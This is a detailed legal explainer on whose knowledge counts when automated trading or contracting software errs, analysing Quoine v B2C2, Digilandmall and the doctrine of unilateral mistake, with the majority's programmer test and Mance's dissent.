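# Whose knowledge and intent count when an autonomous trading or contracting system errs

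## How machines make contracts, and why the law asks what a party knew

In law, attribution means treating an act or a state of mind as that of a particular person or company. Many legal rules depend on what somebody knew or intended, and courts must attribute knowledge or intent to apply them. A buyer who knew that the seller had misstated the price may be unable to enforce the contract. A false statement is fraudulent only if the person who made it did not believe it. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that recommends law reform in England and Wales, gives the example of perjury, where the prosecution must prove that the witness knew the statement was false or did not believe it to be true.

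Software now makes many contracts, often without any person being aware of the deal when it is made. Trading programs place orders within milliseconds, and web shops confirm sales overnight. AI agents, which are programs built on an AI model that act towards a goal with little human input, can search for a hotel room, negotiate the rate and book it. Singapore's highest court considered an alleged mistake in automated cryptocurrency trades in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Its judgment rests on older law about how contracts are formed and what happens when one party makes a mistake.

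### Binding an owner who is not there

Common-law courts (those of England, Singapore and other places that inherited English judge-made law) decide whether there was a "meeting of minds" by looking at what the parties' words and conduct would convey to a reasonable observer, not at what each party privately thought. The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Chwee Kin Keong and Others v Digilandmall.com Pte Ltd* (2005) gives commercial certainty as the reason. If a seller could escape the contract by proving that he privately meant something else, no buyer could rely on a signed document.

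This objective approach allows a machine to bind its owner. The leading example is the England and Wales Court of Appeal's decision in *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking Ltd* (1970). Francis Thornton took a ticket from a machine at an automatic car park, and the owner later relied on conditions to which the ticket referred. Whether those conditions counted depended on when the contract was formed. Lord Denning reasoned that the owner makes an offer by holding the machine out as ready to receive money, and the customer accepts by putting money in the slot, after which protesting to the machine has no effect. The contract can therefore form without anyone at the car park knowing that a customer has arrived. Terms on a notice at the machine are part of the offer, but terms that the customer first sees on the ticket come too late.

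An English tax case, *R (on the application of Software Solutions Partners Ltd) v CRC* (2007), took the idea further. Software Solutions Partners supplied a system to insurers and to the brokers who arrange policies for customers. According to *Taxation*'s report of the case, customs officials had ruled that the software could assess and accept risk on the insurers' behalf, and later that the company's services did not qualify for exemption from value added tax. The High Court therefore had to decide how a policy was formed. A broker typed in the customer's details. The software calculated quotes from criteria the insurers had agreed with the software company in advance, and determined whether the risk was acceptable without referring back to anyone. Once the customer accepted a price, the software generated the policy. As the Singapore Court of Appeal later summarised the ruling, the policy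 bound an insurer that was "temporarily unaware of it", because the insurer had invited brokers to contract through the software and undertaken to honour the result.

The judge compared this with the car park, but the insurers had given up more control. The car park's owner had set the terms and posted them on a board, whereas each insurer had chosen only a method for setting terms and learned afterwards what it had promised and to whom.

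In 2021 the Law Commission concluded, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Smart legal contracts under English law*, that computers can carry out offer and acceptance. It also concluded that whether the parties "held out" their programs for the purpose of reaching agreement is a question of fact. Many countries also have statutes that allow contracts to take electronic form. The program never becomes a party, since only persons, human or corporate, can contract. Holder and McDonald (2026), in *The impact of agentic AI on English contract law*, say that English law attributes a contract made through a program to whoever deployed the program. They think the objective test may cover offers generated by an AI system, provided the system stays within limits set by people who intend to contract, but they are less sure about transactions whose terms no human reviews.

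One proposed answer, which the law firm Gilbert + Tobin credits to the commentator Oliver, is that anyone who sets up a program to contract for them makes an open offer on whatever terms the program reaches. On that view, it is easy to find a contract. Knowledge becomes important for the separate question of what to do about a contract that one side would never have made if it had understood what it was agreeing to.

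### Old oats, hare skins and S$66 printers

By default, a party who makes a mistake remains bound by the contract. The exception is unilateral mistake, where only one party is mistaken and the other knows it. A party who knows that the other did not mean the offer as written cannot claim that the two agreed.

*Smith v Hughes* (1871) distinguishes a known mistake about the goods, which does not prevent a contract, from a known mistake about the contract's terms, which does. A farmer gave a racehorse trainer's manager a sample of new oats, and the trainer agreed to buy but then refused to complete the purchase, saying he had contracted for old oats. The trial judge told the jury to find for the trainer if the word "old" had come up in conversation, or if the farmer had believed that the trainer believed he was contracting for old oats. The appeal judges ordered a new trial because the jury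 could easily misread the second alternative. If the trainer merely thought that the oats were old, the farmer could notice the mistake, say nothing and still enforce the sale. But if the trainer thought that the farmer was promising him old oats, and the farmer knew this, there was no agreement.

The distinction can produce harsh results. In *Statoil v Louis Dreyfus* (2008), which the Singapore Court of Appeal cites alongside the oats case, two companies settled a claim for demurrage, the money due when a ship is kept too long at port. The claimant's employee had calculated the sum as if the ship had finished unloading on 13 October 2006, when it had actually finished on 24 October. The other side's employee noticed the error before the settlement and said nothing. The settlement was still binding, because the date was the claimant's reason for accepting the figure, not a term of the deal.

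A mistake about the price itself is different. In *Hartog v Colin & Shields* (1939), the sellers offered Argentine hare skins at a price per pound when they meant the same price per piece. The parties had negotiated by the piece, as was usual in the trade, so the buyer must have noticed the mistake, and the court refused to enforce the bargain.

*Digilandmall* involved a pricing mistake like the one in the hare skins case, but in an online sale. On 8 January 2003 an employee of a company related to the Singapore web shop Digilandmall, working on a training template, accidentally changed the price of a laser printer from S$3,854 to S$66 on three websites and replaced its description with the number "55". Nobody at the shop noticed for five days. In that time 784 people ordered 4,086 printers, and the automated system recorded each order as a "successful transaction". Six buyers, who together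 had ordered 1,606 printers, sued when the shop refused to deliver.

The buyers lost because of evidence of what they were thinking early on 13 January. A friend had told one buyer in an online chat that the price was probably a mistake, and the buyer replied that he hoped the shop had not yet noticed. He ordered a hundred printers, then emailed 54 friends and associates to say that he did not know whether the price was an error. Others looked the model up, found that it sold for about US$2,000, and ordered more. The buyers argued that a low price might have meant clearance stock. The judges rejected this because nobody would order a hundred obsolete printers to resell at a profit.

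One buyer, woken by his brother at about three in the morning, asked him to order some printers on his behalf but didn't say how many. The brother ordered 330. The court treated the brother as the buyer's legal agent, a person with authority to act for and bind another (the principal), and imputed the brother's knowledge to the buyer. An agent's knowledge can therefore count as the principal's even when the principal has hardly thought about the deal.

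### Degrees of knowing

Explaining how much the other party must have known requires some terms that also appear in the law of fraud and market manipulation. Suppose a woman is selling a used car whose brakes are failing.

| State of mind | Meaning | The car seller |
|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | She really knew. | Her mechanic told her that the brakes were failing. |
| Wilful blindness | She suspected the truth and avoided finding out. Courts treat this as actual knowledge. | She guessed what the mechanic's report said and left the envelope shut. |
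| Constructive knowledge | A reasonable person in her position would have known. | She noticed nothing, though any ordinary driver would have heard the grinding. |
| Intent | She acted in order to bring something about. | She told the buyer that the brakes were sound so as to get the full price. |
| Recklessness | She went ahead without caring about the truth, or while aware of a serious risk. | She had no idea what state the brakes were in and called them sound anyway. |

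Intent concerns what she was trying to achieve, so it does not follow from knowledge alone, because she might know about the brakes and forget to mention them. The meaning of recklessness depends on the area of law. In the civil wrong of deceit, it means not caring whether a statement is true. For the English offence of making misleading statements to investors, the Law Commission describes it as being aware of a risk and unreasonably deciding to take it.

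The distinction between actual and constructive knowledge is clear in principle but hard to apply in court. Defendants seldom admit what they knew, so judges infer it from the circumstances, and what a reasonable person in the same position would have realised counts as evidence. A faint doubt does not oblige a buyer to investigate. In *Digilandmall* the Singapore Court of Appeal adopted a test from the English judge Jonathan Mance, who later dissented in *Quoine*. The test requires a "real reason to suppose the existence of a mistake", and the buyer must actually have been aware of that reason.

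### The two Singapore rules

Singapore applies one rule at common law and another in equity, the body of principles English judges developed to soften the common law where it led to unjust results.

At common law, a contract is void, meaning it never legally existed, if the mistake concerns a fundamental term, such as price, and the other party actually knew of the mistake. In equity, constructive knowledge can be enough, but only together with unconscionable conduct, which the cases also call sharp practice. The contract is then voidable, so it stands until a court sets it aside, and the court can attach conditions. If one of the printer buyers had taken delivery and resold to an innocent third party, that third party could have acquired no rights under a void contract, but a court would have considered their position before setting aside a voidable one.

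The equitable rule is narrow. The same court held in 2005 that unconscionable conduct must rest on facts the person really knew, since nobody can act against conscience in ignorance. The rule therefore covers a buyer who suspects a mistake and deliberately says nothing, where the judges cannot quite find that he knew, but not someone who carelessly misses an obvious error. One of the six printer buyers came close to this. He had telephoned the shop later that day to confirm his orders, and the judges had "some slight reservation" about the finding that he actually knew. They let the finding stand and added that equity would have undone his purchases anyway. In 2020 the Singapore Court of Appeal acknowledged the tension in requiring both constructive knowledge and conscious wrongdoing, but did not resolve it. It also left open whether equity covers mistaken assumptions about the circumstances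 as well as mistakes about terms.

English law may not have the equitable rule. In *Great Peace Shipping* the English Court of Appeal denied that equity could undo a contract for a mistake that both parties shared, and the trial judge in *Digilandmall* thought the same should apply when only one party was mistaken. The Singapore Court of Appeal disagreed, citing two later English High Court decisions that accepted that the remedy had survived. By 2020 it thought the English authorities were, on balance, against the remedy. A claimant in London who can prove only that the other side should have known of the mistake therefore has a weak case.

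### The people behind the program

In every mistake case so far, the knowledge in question belonged to a person who took part in the deal or sent someone to do so. With software, there may be several people or companies whose knowledge could count, none of them present when the contract is made. In the insurance system, Software Solutions Partners was the programmer, which wrote the rules the software followed. The insurers were deployers, which put the system to work for their own purposes, though another company had built it. The brokers were users, who operated it to get quotes. A court looking into a wrong quote could at least have traced it to a criterion that somebody had chosen.

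AI lengthens the chain, and a developer, the company that trains or builds an AI model, may never meet the people who rely on it. The Law Commission gives the example of a healthcare provider that commissions a diagnostic system. The provider's contractor obtains a general-purpose model from a developer and trains it further on data that a specialist firm helped to prepare, while another company writes the surrounding software. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that promotes English law for new technology, published a similar list of parties for civil claims. Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* gives that list as data providers, model developers, application developers, hosts, users and third parties. Knowledge is likely to be divided among them. The data firm may know of a flaw in the examples and the deployer may know of a series of complaints,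 without either having the other's information.

What a programmer can know also depends on how the software came to behave as it does. For much of the twentieth century AI systems mostly followed rules that people had written into them. Such systems tend to be deterministic, always giving the same output for the same input, and their authors can usually explain why a given input leads where it does. Machine learning works differently. The system adjusts itself by processing data or pursuing rewards, and the result is learned behaviour that no person wrote down. AlphaGo, the program that beat professional players of the board game Go, once made a move that baffled expert observers and later proved sound. Nobody had taught it that move, so its programmers could not have said beforehand why it would be played. (A trained system can be deterministic too. What it lacks is a human author for each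 rule.)

Even simple, rule-following programs are awkward for the law of mistake. According to the Law Commission, the relevant person must have the required knowledge, not the AI system. Yet the owner of a trading program does not know that a contract is about to arise, let alone that the other side has made an error. Taken literally, this would exempt anyone who trades by machine from the doctrine of unilateral mistake, however gross the error. The academics Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik said this result "cannot be correct" in a commentary that the *Quoine* majority quoted. The programmer thought about what the software should do, but perhaps months before there was any mistake to know about. Staff may discover the error the next morning, after the contract exists. Agency law easily resolved the case of the sleepy printer buyer, who left his order to his brother, but it requires the agent to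 be a person. If he had left the order to a program instead, it is unclear whose knowledge a court could have attributed to him.

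## The Quoine trades and the programmer test

In *Quoine*, both sides left their trading to programs, and nobody knew of the disputed trades until they were over. Quoine Pte Ltd ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore. B2C2 Ltd, an English company, traded there with software that one of its founders, Maxime Boonen, had written almost alone. Late on 19 April 2017, the software sold ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, for bitcoin at about 250 times the market price. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. B2C2 won in *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019), which Simon Thorley decided alone in the Singapore International Commercial Court. On appeal, four of the five judges upheld B2C2's contract claim, and the fifth, Jonathan Mance, dissented. The majority included the Chief Justice of Singapore and a former Chief Justice of Australia, according to Fountain Court Chambers'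 *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020).

### The night of 19 April 2017

Quoine's exchange kept an order book, a running list of offers to buy and sell. A trader could post a limit order, which sets a price, or a market order, which trades at the best price on the list. Market makers continually post limit orders to both buy and sell, and earn the small gap between the two prices. B2C2 was a market maker on the exchange, but Quoine itself was the main one. Its chief technology officer, Mario Gomez Lozada, estimated that Quoine made about 98% of the market-making trades. Quoine used an in-house program, the Quoter, to collect prices from four other exchanges and post new orders based on them.

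On 13 April Quoine changed several passwords for security reasons and forgot to make the matching changes to the Quoter. The program stopped receiving outside prices and stopped posting orders to trade ether for bitcoin. Staff received no warning because the setting that should have produced one was off. Over six days, customers used up the remaining orders, until the book was, in Lozada's words, "abnormally thin".

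This affected customers who traded with borrowed funds. Two of them, Pulsar Trading Capital and Yu Tomita, had borrowed ether from Quoine and would have to buy ether to repay it. The exchange constantly estimated what this would cost by simulating the purchase against the offers then on its order book (Singapore Court of Appeal, paragraph 13). Suppose a customer owes 100 ether. If plenty is on offer at 0.04 bitcoin each, repayment costs 4 bitcoin. If only 20 ether are on offer at that price and the next seller wants 1 bitcoin each, repayment costs 80.8 bitcoin. The customer now seems unable to repay, though the price of ether on other exchanges hasn't moved. Quoine's software then closed the customer's position by placing a market order for the ether without first contacting the customer.

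The exchange began to close Pulsar's position at 11.31 pm, Greenwich time. Pulsar's order first took the cheapest ether on the book, at roughly 0.039 to 0.042 bitcoin, including offers that Quoine had posted before the Quoter failed. Then it took traders' offers at between 0.05 and 1 bitcoin, including one of Pulsar's own at 0.07. B2C2's program had stayed out of the market until then because it had recently sold enough ether elsewhere. At 11.52 pm it posted offers at 10 and 9.99999 bitcoin, and Pulsar's order took them because nothing cheaper was left. A minute later the exchange began to close Tomita's position too, and he also bought from B2C2. Thorley found that B2C2's offers had not caused either customer's collateral to fall short.

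There were 13 trades according to the appeal judgment and seven according to the trial judgment. B2C2 sold 309.2518 ether for 3,092.517116 bitcoin. At the market rate of about 0.04 bitcoin per ether, the ether was worth about 12.4 bitcoin, so B2C2 gained about 3,080 bitcoin. Pulsar's account held about 13.5 bitcoin, too little to pay its share. The exchange still debited more than 3,000 bitcoin and left the balance negative, because Quoine had never programmed it to check whether a customer could afford a forced purchase. Lozada accepted at trial that this was poor design.

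Boonen saw the trades early the next morning and emailed Quoine with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Lozada, under pressure from Pulsar, cancelled the trades that day. By then B2C2's program had used nine exchanges to sell almost a third of the bitcoin.

### Why Boonen wrote in a price of ten bitcoin

Paragraphs 16 to 18 of the appeal judgment describe how B2C2's program set its prices. The program read the 20 best orders on the exchange, ignored those below a certain size and calculated a price from the rest. Each trading strategy in a chain then adjusted that price before the program posted an order. If the order book was empty or held only orders below that size, the program had no starting price and the whole chain failed.

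Boonen chose not to let the program stop when that happened, because B2C2 traded around the clock on 15 exchanges and its only human traders, the two founders, watched the trades only from 8 am to 6 pm. He had the program always add invented prices to its internal copy of the order book, so that it would never run out of prices. The judgments call these "virtual" or "deep" prices. In April 2017 the deep price was 10 bitcoin for selling an ether and 0.00001 bitcoin for buying one. In normal conditions nobody would trade at either price.

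Any number would have kept the program running, so much of the trial was about why Boonen had chosen ten. He had first used a figure close to infinity for every pair of currencies, then replaced it with another single figure, which worked out at about 50 bitcoin per ether. By June 2016 B2C2 was also trading bitcoin against the volatile South African rand, and he gave each pair its own number. He considered 50 too high for ether because the deep price was also supposed to act as a safety limit if the market really did move sharply, and a limit of 50 would almost never take effect. An exchange might also reject an order at 50. If a trade did go through at the deep price, he wanted it to be favourable enough that B2C2 "would not regret it".

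Quoine's expert witness, Vikram Kapoor, saw signs of another motive in the code. Cutting the price from 50 to 10 made the exchange less likely to reject the order, and so made B2C2 more likely to sell at that price. In practice, a minimum order size kept the deep buying price off the exchange, but Boonen had set no limit on how much bitcoin a sale could bring in. Kapoor also suspected that, after the Quoter failed on 13 April, B2C2 had changed its settings to profit from the thinning market. The Singapore International Commercial Court held that the judge, not an expert, had to decide what Boonen intended. Thorley accepted that the program capped the quantity of ether because Boonen thought ether was the riskier currency, and that the changes on 13 April were routine. If liability depends on what a programmer was thinking, old versions of the code and the reasons for changing a number become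 central evidence.

### Why Quoine had to rely on mistake

Under Quoine's terms, an order was "irreversible" once the exchange had filled it. Quoine argued that this clause bound only its customers, and that the contract had an unwritten term allowing it to reverse abnormal trades. The Singapore Court of Appeal rejected both arguments (paragraphs 71 to 74), because the clause bound Quoine too and a court cannot add an unwritten term that contradicts a written one.

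Quoine also pointed to a risk statement on its website, posted four weeks before the trades, under which it could cancel a transaction based on "an aberrant value". The judges held that the statement never became part of the contract, because Quoine had uploaded it without telling customers that their terms had changed. The majority added that the statement covered cases where Quoine's system produced a price the customer had not intended, whereas B2C2's program had offered ether at the price Boonen had set. Other exchanges had an express right to cancel obvious errors, and Quoine gave itself one in September 2017.

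That left the argument that the trades were invalid. Quoine was not a party to the trades, which were contracts between B2C2 and the two customers, but at paragraph 78 the majority assumed, without deciding, that it could rely on its customers' mistake to excuse the cancellation. Its other defences failed. B2C2 was not mistaken about its own price, so the two sides had not shared a mistake, and B2C2 was not unjustly enriched by money it received under a valid contract. The appeal judges accepted that Quoine had not held the bitcoin on trust, but it still owed B2C2 damages for breach of contract, with the amount to be decided at a later hearing.

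### The trial judge's rule

At trial, Quoine argued that the judge should imagine the traders meeting on the "floor of the exchange" that night and consider what they would have known and agreed. B2C2 replied that only knowledge at the moment of contracting could count, and nobody knew anything then. The judge, Thorley, rejected both positions. He considered an imaginary conversation artificial because the traders had chosen to deal through computers. Under B2C2's position, however, he could not apply the law of mistake.

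Thorley began with a kitchen blender. A cook puts in the ingredients and switches it on, so the relevant knowledge is hers, and she has it while the machine runs. With a trading program, the programmer has already decided how it will trade before anyone switches it on. Thorley therefore held, at paragraph 211 of his judgment, that where a deterministic program acts, a court should look at what the programmer knew when writing the relevant part. Quoine had suggested looking at the programmer's knowledge as a way of answering its imaginary-meeting question. Thorley left artificial intelligence that might have "a mind of its own" for another case.

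To decide whether Boonen had constructive knowledge, Thorley put the hypothetical reasonable person in Boonen's exact position, with Boonen's reasons for choosing the price. Since those reasons were rational, Thorley saw no room for constructive knowledge once he had found that Boonen did not actually know of the mistake. Under this approach, a programmer with a sensible reason for a line of code will usually not be found to have constructive knowledge, even if an outsider would have seen at once what else the line might do.

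### The majority's test

At paragraphs 97 and 98, the Singapore Court of Appeal agreed with Thorley about whose mind to examine. Working backwards from the trade, the majority reasoned that B2C2's program made the offer but could do only what its programmer had set it to do, and the parties themselves knew nothing about the deal, so only the programmer's thinking could explain the offer. The majority also refused to suppose that the parties had met on the trading floor, because they had agreed to deal without seeing the terms first and had not bargained for a right to review the result. Supposing that they had looked at the price would give them a last look that they had chosen to do without.

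The majority departed from Thorley on timing. Under paragraph 99, the relevant period runs from the programming until the contract forms, and the knowledge of "the person running the algorithm" counts as well as the programmer's. Someone might discover the other side's mistake after the code is finished and leave the program running to profit from it. WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading* says this approach "deviates somewhat" from the trial decision. Under Thorley's rule, a firm that discovered a fault in an exchange could have kept exploiting it as long as nobody changed the code.

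The court next considered what the programmer must know. Low and Mik had objected that a programmer cannot know of a mistake that has not yet happened. The majority replied that the law concerns a type of mistake, so Boonen did not have to foresee that Quoine would forget to update a program. They said at paragraph 103 that the question was whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that the offer "would only ever be accepted by a party operating under a mistake".

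The words "only ever" make this very hard to prove. A programmer might expect that 99 out of 100 people who accept her price will have made an error, and that the last will be a trader who desperately needs ether in a market panic. On a literal reading, she lacks the required knowledge. Paragraph 104 also has a looser version, which requires only that the programmer contemplated, or should have contemplated, that a mistake "might arise" and designed the program to exploit it. The two versions can lead to different results. The majority applied the strict one to Boonen, so it is the safer guide to what they decided.

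The programmer must also have been "acting to take advantage" of the mistake. This is an odd requirement at common law, where actual knowledge is enough by itself. The court in the hare skins case did not need to find that the buyer had planned to exploit sellers' mistakes. Only the equitable rule also requires bad conduct, but paragraph 103 combines the two rules in one question and applies that requirement to both. Taken literally, it would make a mistake harder to prove against a firm that trades by program than against a person who trades by hand. The majority may not have meant to change the law, since two paragraphs later they restate the usual requirements of each rule separately.

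### What the judges found about Boonen

The appeal judges had not heard the witnesses and were reluctant to overturn Thorley's findings. In paragraphs 117 to 127 they accepted that Boonen had never thought about the relationship between margin traders and their lenders, so he could not have planned to profit from forced purchases. He set the deep price mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. He knew that the order book might empty and that his program would then offer ether at ten bitcoin, but he thought a sale at that price unlikely and had not considered in detail how one might happen.

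Quoine's best evidence was Boonen's statement under cross-examination that the deep price was a circuit breaker for "when the unfathomable actually crystallises". Quoine argued that anything so unfathomable was bound to be a serious error, and that Boonen must have known it. Thorley found this the most troubling part of the case. He accepted that Boonen knew an error, perhaps his own, might be one cause of such a trade. But he found that, because the currencies were new and volatile, Boonen did not believe error was the only possible cause. Under the "only ever" version of the test, that finding was enough to defeat Quoine.

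There was also no evidence that Boonen learned of the problem between 13 and 19 April. Quoine's market in ether and bitcoin was a small one among the many B2C2 traded in, and he did not check it every day. The majority held that his email about a "database breakdown" did not count because he sent it after the contracts had formed. If anything, they thought, it helped B2C2, since a man who had set a trap would hardly have been so surprised. Mance, in dissent, thought the same email showed what any reasonable trader would have recognised at once.

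At paragraph 126, the majority say that Boonen would have had to foresee "a perfect storm of events", beginning with the Quoter's failure and ending with sales at the deep price. This is hard to reconcile with their own earlier test, which requires a programmer to foresee only the type of mistake, not its details. Boonen's best answer was that he thought a sale at ten bitcoin could happen without anybody having made a mistake, and that he had not written the program to take advantage of people who had.

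Another reason the equitable claim failed was that B2C2 had not behaved unconscionably. Both courts called Boonen's choice of price opportunistic but not sinister. He hoped B2C2 would profit if the unlikely happened, and Thorley saw nothing wrong with preferring a profit to a loss.

### A mistake about the exchange, not the price

The majority had already found a more basic problem with Quoine's defence. At paragraphs 114 and 115, they held that a mistake must concern a term of the contract, at least at common law, and that this one did not. Thorley had accepted that Pulsar believed it would be buying at close to the market price, and he treated this as a mistake about a term. The majority disagreed because B2C2's program offered ether for ten bitcoin, as Boonen had written it to do, and Pulsar's order was to buy at the best available price, which was ten bitcoin. Pulsar's mistake was to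 assume that the exchange would work properly, or would stop trading if it did not.

The majority gave an example. B tells A something false, and A therefore accepts an offer from C that A would otherwise have refused. If C had no part in the falsehood and did not know of it, A cannot escape the contract with C. The customers were in A's position, Quoine in B's and B2C2 in C's. The majority also compared the customers with the claimant in *Statoil*. That claimant had a stronger case, because the other side had noticed the claimant's error about the date, but it still lost.

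Nobody entered a wrong price in *Quoine*, whereas in *Digilandmall* an employee had entered a price of S$66 that the shop never meant to offer. If two programs both work as written, it is hard to see how the common-law rule could ever apply to the price they produce, however absurd. A person who typed a wrong figure could still rely on the rule, and perhaps so could a firm whose program had a bug.

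The majority said at paragraph 116 that the absence of a mistake about a term might "in a sense" be enough to decide the case, at least at common law. But the equitable rule might still cover a mistake about something other than a term, so they assumed that there was a relevant mistake and considered whether B2C2 knew of it.

Under the doctrine of precedent, the reasons necessary for a decision bind lower courts, while other remarks are only persuasive. At common law the trades would have stood even if Boonen had known everything, so a later judge could treat the programmer test as a remark, or at most as a second reason for the same result. The test has more weight in equity, although English law may not have the equitable rule. The majority left the scope of that rule open and rejected Quoine's claim because B2C2 neither had constructive knowledge nor behaved unconscionably (paragraph 92).

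Singapore's lower courts will probably still follow the programmer test. The majority set it out at length with help from Professor Goh Yihan, whom they had appointed to advise the court, and he had proposed much the same approach. They saw themselves as adapting existing law to deterministic programs, and said any more fundamental redesign might be better left to legislation.

An English court might accept only part of the test. Travers Smith's *Longley v PPB Entertainment* reports that, in an experienced gambler's claim, Mrs Justice Ellenbogen said a party relying on unilateral mistake must show that the other side actually knew of it. Her comment was not necessary to the decision, so it does not bind other judges. If they follow it, a claim of unilateral mistake would fail in England against a programmer who should have realised, but did not, that only a mistaken person would accept her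 price. The comment does not address whose knowledge counts when software makes the contract.

### Three variations on the case

Some invented cases show where the programmer test works and where it has problems. In the first, a trading firm's program is written to profit from typing errors on a website where sellers list cryptocurrency at fixed prices. It instantly buys anything priced at a tenth of the market rate or less, and the programmer's notes explain that sellers sometimes misplace a decimal point. A seller who means to ask for 0.04 bitcoin types 0.004, and the program buys.

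This is the easiest case for the test, and the sale should be void. The price is a term of the contract, and the seller did not mean it, just as the sellers of the hare skins did not mean theirs. The programmer knew nothing about this particular seller, but she foresaw this type of mistake and wrote the program to profit from it.

Suppose she says that the program was also meant to find people who needed money quickly and had priced low on purpose. If that is true, she also expected sellers who were not mistaken, and the firm could keep the coins under the "only ever" wording but not under the looser wording of paragraph 104. A judge might well doubt her story, because sellers in a hurry rarely take 90% off, and somebody looking for misplaced decimal points would choose a threshold of exactly one tenth.

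In the second case the programmer is innocent, but an operator later learns of the fault. Suppose Quoine's exchange had gone on making forced purchases until two in the morning. At midnight an employee of the selling firm realises from the screen that the exchange has lost its outside prices, and leaves the program running because the sales are so profitable. The sales before midnight stand. Under Thorley's rule the later ones would stand too, since nobody knew of any fault when the code was written. The majority extended the relevant period to cover this sort of conduct.

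Yet the customers might still lose at common law. They are mistaken about whether the exchange is working, which on the majority's reasoning is not a mistake about a term. As in *Statoil*, the other side's silence would not undo the contract. The customers would have to rely on equity and persuade a court to settle the question that the majority left open. They would also need to show why the employee did nothing. Paragraph 99 describes a person who leaves the program running "intending thereby to take advantage", which would not cover someone who noticed the fault but did nothing because they assumed the exchange would deal with it. However, a judge might not believe that explanation when thousands of bitcoin were coming in.

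The third case returns to the program that catches typing errors, but the programmer left the firm five years ago and nobody there remembers why the program buys at a tenth of the market price. Under paragraphs 97 and 98, her knowledge at the time of programming still counts, so the seller should get his coins back even though everyone now at the firm is innocent. That seems fair, since the firm would otherwise keep a profit from a trap it paid her to build. The majority quote the commentators Nik Yeo and Joseph Farmer, who suggest that a programmer's state of mind can be treated as continuing while the code stays consistent with it. That deals with the passage of time, but it does not explain why a former employee's thoughts should count as the firm's.

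Knowledge she gains after leaving should be treated differently. Suppose she had written only an innocent fallback price like Boonen's, and then read in the news that the exchange had failed. Paragraph 99 covers a programmer who learns of a mistake before the contract forms and allows the program to continue. She can no longer stop the program, so she has not allowed it to continue, and it would make little sense to hold her new knowledge against the firm.

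Proving what a programmer knew can also be difficult. Thorley made his findings after a long cross-examination in which Boonen explained, among other things, why 50 had become 10. If the programmer has disappeared, a court may have only the code and any surviving notes. The party claiming mistake has to prove knowledge, so missing evidence helps the firm that ran the program. This problem did not arise in *Quoine*. Boonen had written the code, chosen the price, co-founded the company and monitored its trades, so the court would have examined him whichever of those roles it thought important.

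## The reasonable-trader test and other objections

Mance agreed with the majority in *Quoine* that Quoine's terms gave it no right to cancel the trades. He also accepted, at paragraph 182 of the Singapore Court of Appeal's judgment, that the customers had made no mistake about a term, which ruled out relief at common law. But he would have allowed Quoine to cancel the trades in equity, even though nobody at B2C2 knew anything was wrong until the next morning.

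He had a practical reason for not extending the common law. A trading program can resell what it has bought before any person notices an error. A court could then protect an innocent later buyer only if the first contract was voidable rather than void.

### What any reasonable trader would have seen

Under Mance's test (paragraph 200), a court imagines a reasonable trader on the same exchange who knows what is happening. If that trader could only have thought that the trades resulted from a gross and unintended error, the contract is voidable. Mance said it made no difference whether the court imagined the trader learning of the trades in advance, at the time or afterwards. The trader is hypothetical, but judges already interpret contracts by considering what a reasonable person would have understood.

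This case also involved a real trader, Boonen, who testified that when he first saw the trades he checked both systems, found no obvious fault and thought that something incredible must have happened in the market. Mance said this belief "cannot have lasted more than a second", because B2C2 traded on 15 exchanges and Boonen could see that nothing of the kind had happened. Mance considered the "database breakdown" email, which Boonen sent at 6.15 am, the best evidence of what Boonen thought once he knew of the trades, and found it curious that Thorley's judgment had left it out. Boonen had said that his price was for unfathomable market events, but nobody suggested that one had occurred.

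Mance also thought it odd that the trial had focused on what Pulsar and Tomita believed, even though Quoine's software had placed the orders. He was confident that Quoine had held the same mistaken belief.

Mance limited the remedy at paragraphs 183 and 195. Reversing the trades must be easy and must not harm B2C2 or defeat third parties' rights. The court should also weigh the fault of the party that made the mistake. Quoine had been careless, but he thought not badly enough to justify a loss of perhaps millions of dollars on one side and a matching windfall on the other. He added that the same breakdown could have happened without carelessness, for example if a mouse had eaten through a cable or a hacker had cut the connection.

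The limit on harm could cause trouble in other cases by making the result depend on how quickly the winning program resold. B2C2's program had already sold nearly a third of the bitcoin, but Mance noted that nobody had argued that those sales prevented a reversal. If the program had sold all of it by morning and the price of bitcoin had then doubled, B2C2 could have returned the bitcoin only by buying it back at a heavy loss, and a court applying Mance's limits might well have let the trades stand.

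### Keeping a windfall

Mance's approach would have extended equity further than earlier Singapore cases had. He avoided the tension between constructive knowledge and conscious wrongdoing by saying that it could also be unconscionable to keep a windfall after discovering that it came from an error.

He supported this with a Canadian judge's example, in which two parties agree on a clause, a typist leaves it out, and one party later insists on the document as typed. He also cited his own judgment in an English case about a man who bought a car and kept the valuable number plate that the seller had left on it by mistake. In both examples, however, the parties had made a real bargain that a court could hold them to. B2C2 and Pulsar had never agreed on any price except ten bitcoin, or a fraction less.

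*Resolving Wrongs in Algorithmic Contracting* (Cheong and Zou, 2025) describes a similar disagreement among Australian lawyers. Two senior judges have suggested that when a weaker party was at a special disadvantage, a court can undo the transaction because keeping the benefit is unconscionable, even if obtaining it was not. The academics Rick Bigwood and Pauline Ridge argue that the exploitation must take place when the transaction is formed.

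The test also has a gap. Mance wrote of what "any reasonable trader" would have thought, but B2C2 had itself recognised the error as soon as it looked. At paragraph 204 he left open what should happen if a party in B2C2's position would not have realised there was an error, but should have. His reasoning therefore clearly covers only cases in which the actual trader would have reached the same conclusion as a reasonable trader.

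### The objection about foresight, and the majority's reply

Mance's main objection to the programmer test, at paragraph 192, was that Quoine could satisfy it in only two ways. It could prove either that Boonen had foreseen these particular trades and the error behind them, which is impossible, or that he believed every possible sale at his price would result from a mistake.

Either way, the court ignores what was happening in the market on the night, although those facts are usually what reveal a mistake. In the hare skins case, such facts showed that the buyer must have known the seller had made a mistake. If the court had considered only whether, a year earlier, the buyer believed that nobody would ever sell skins so cheaply, he could probably have thought of a reason why somebody might.

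The majority replied, at paragraph 104, that the parties had chosen to trade without a last look at the terms, and that a court should not add one just before the programs made the contract, let alone afterwards.

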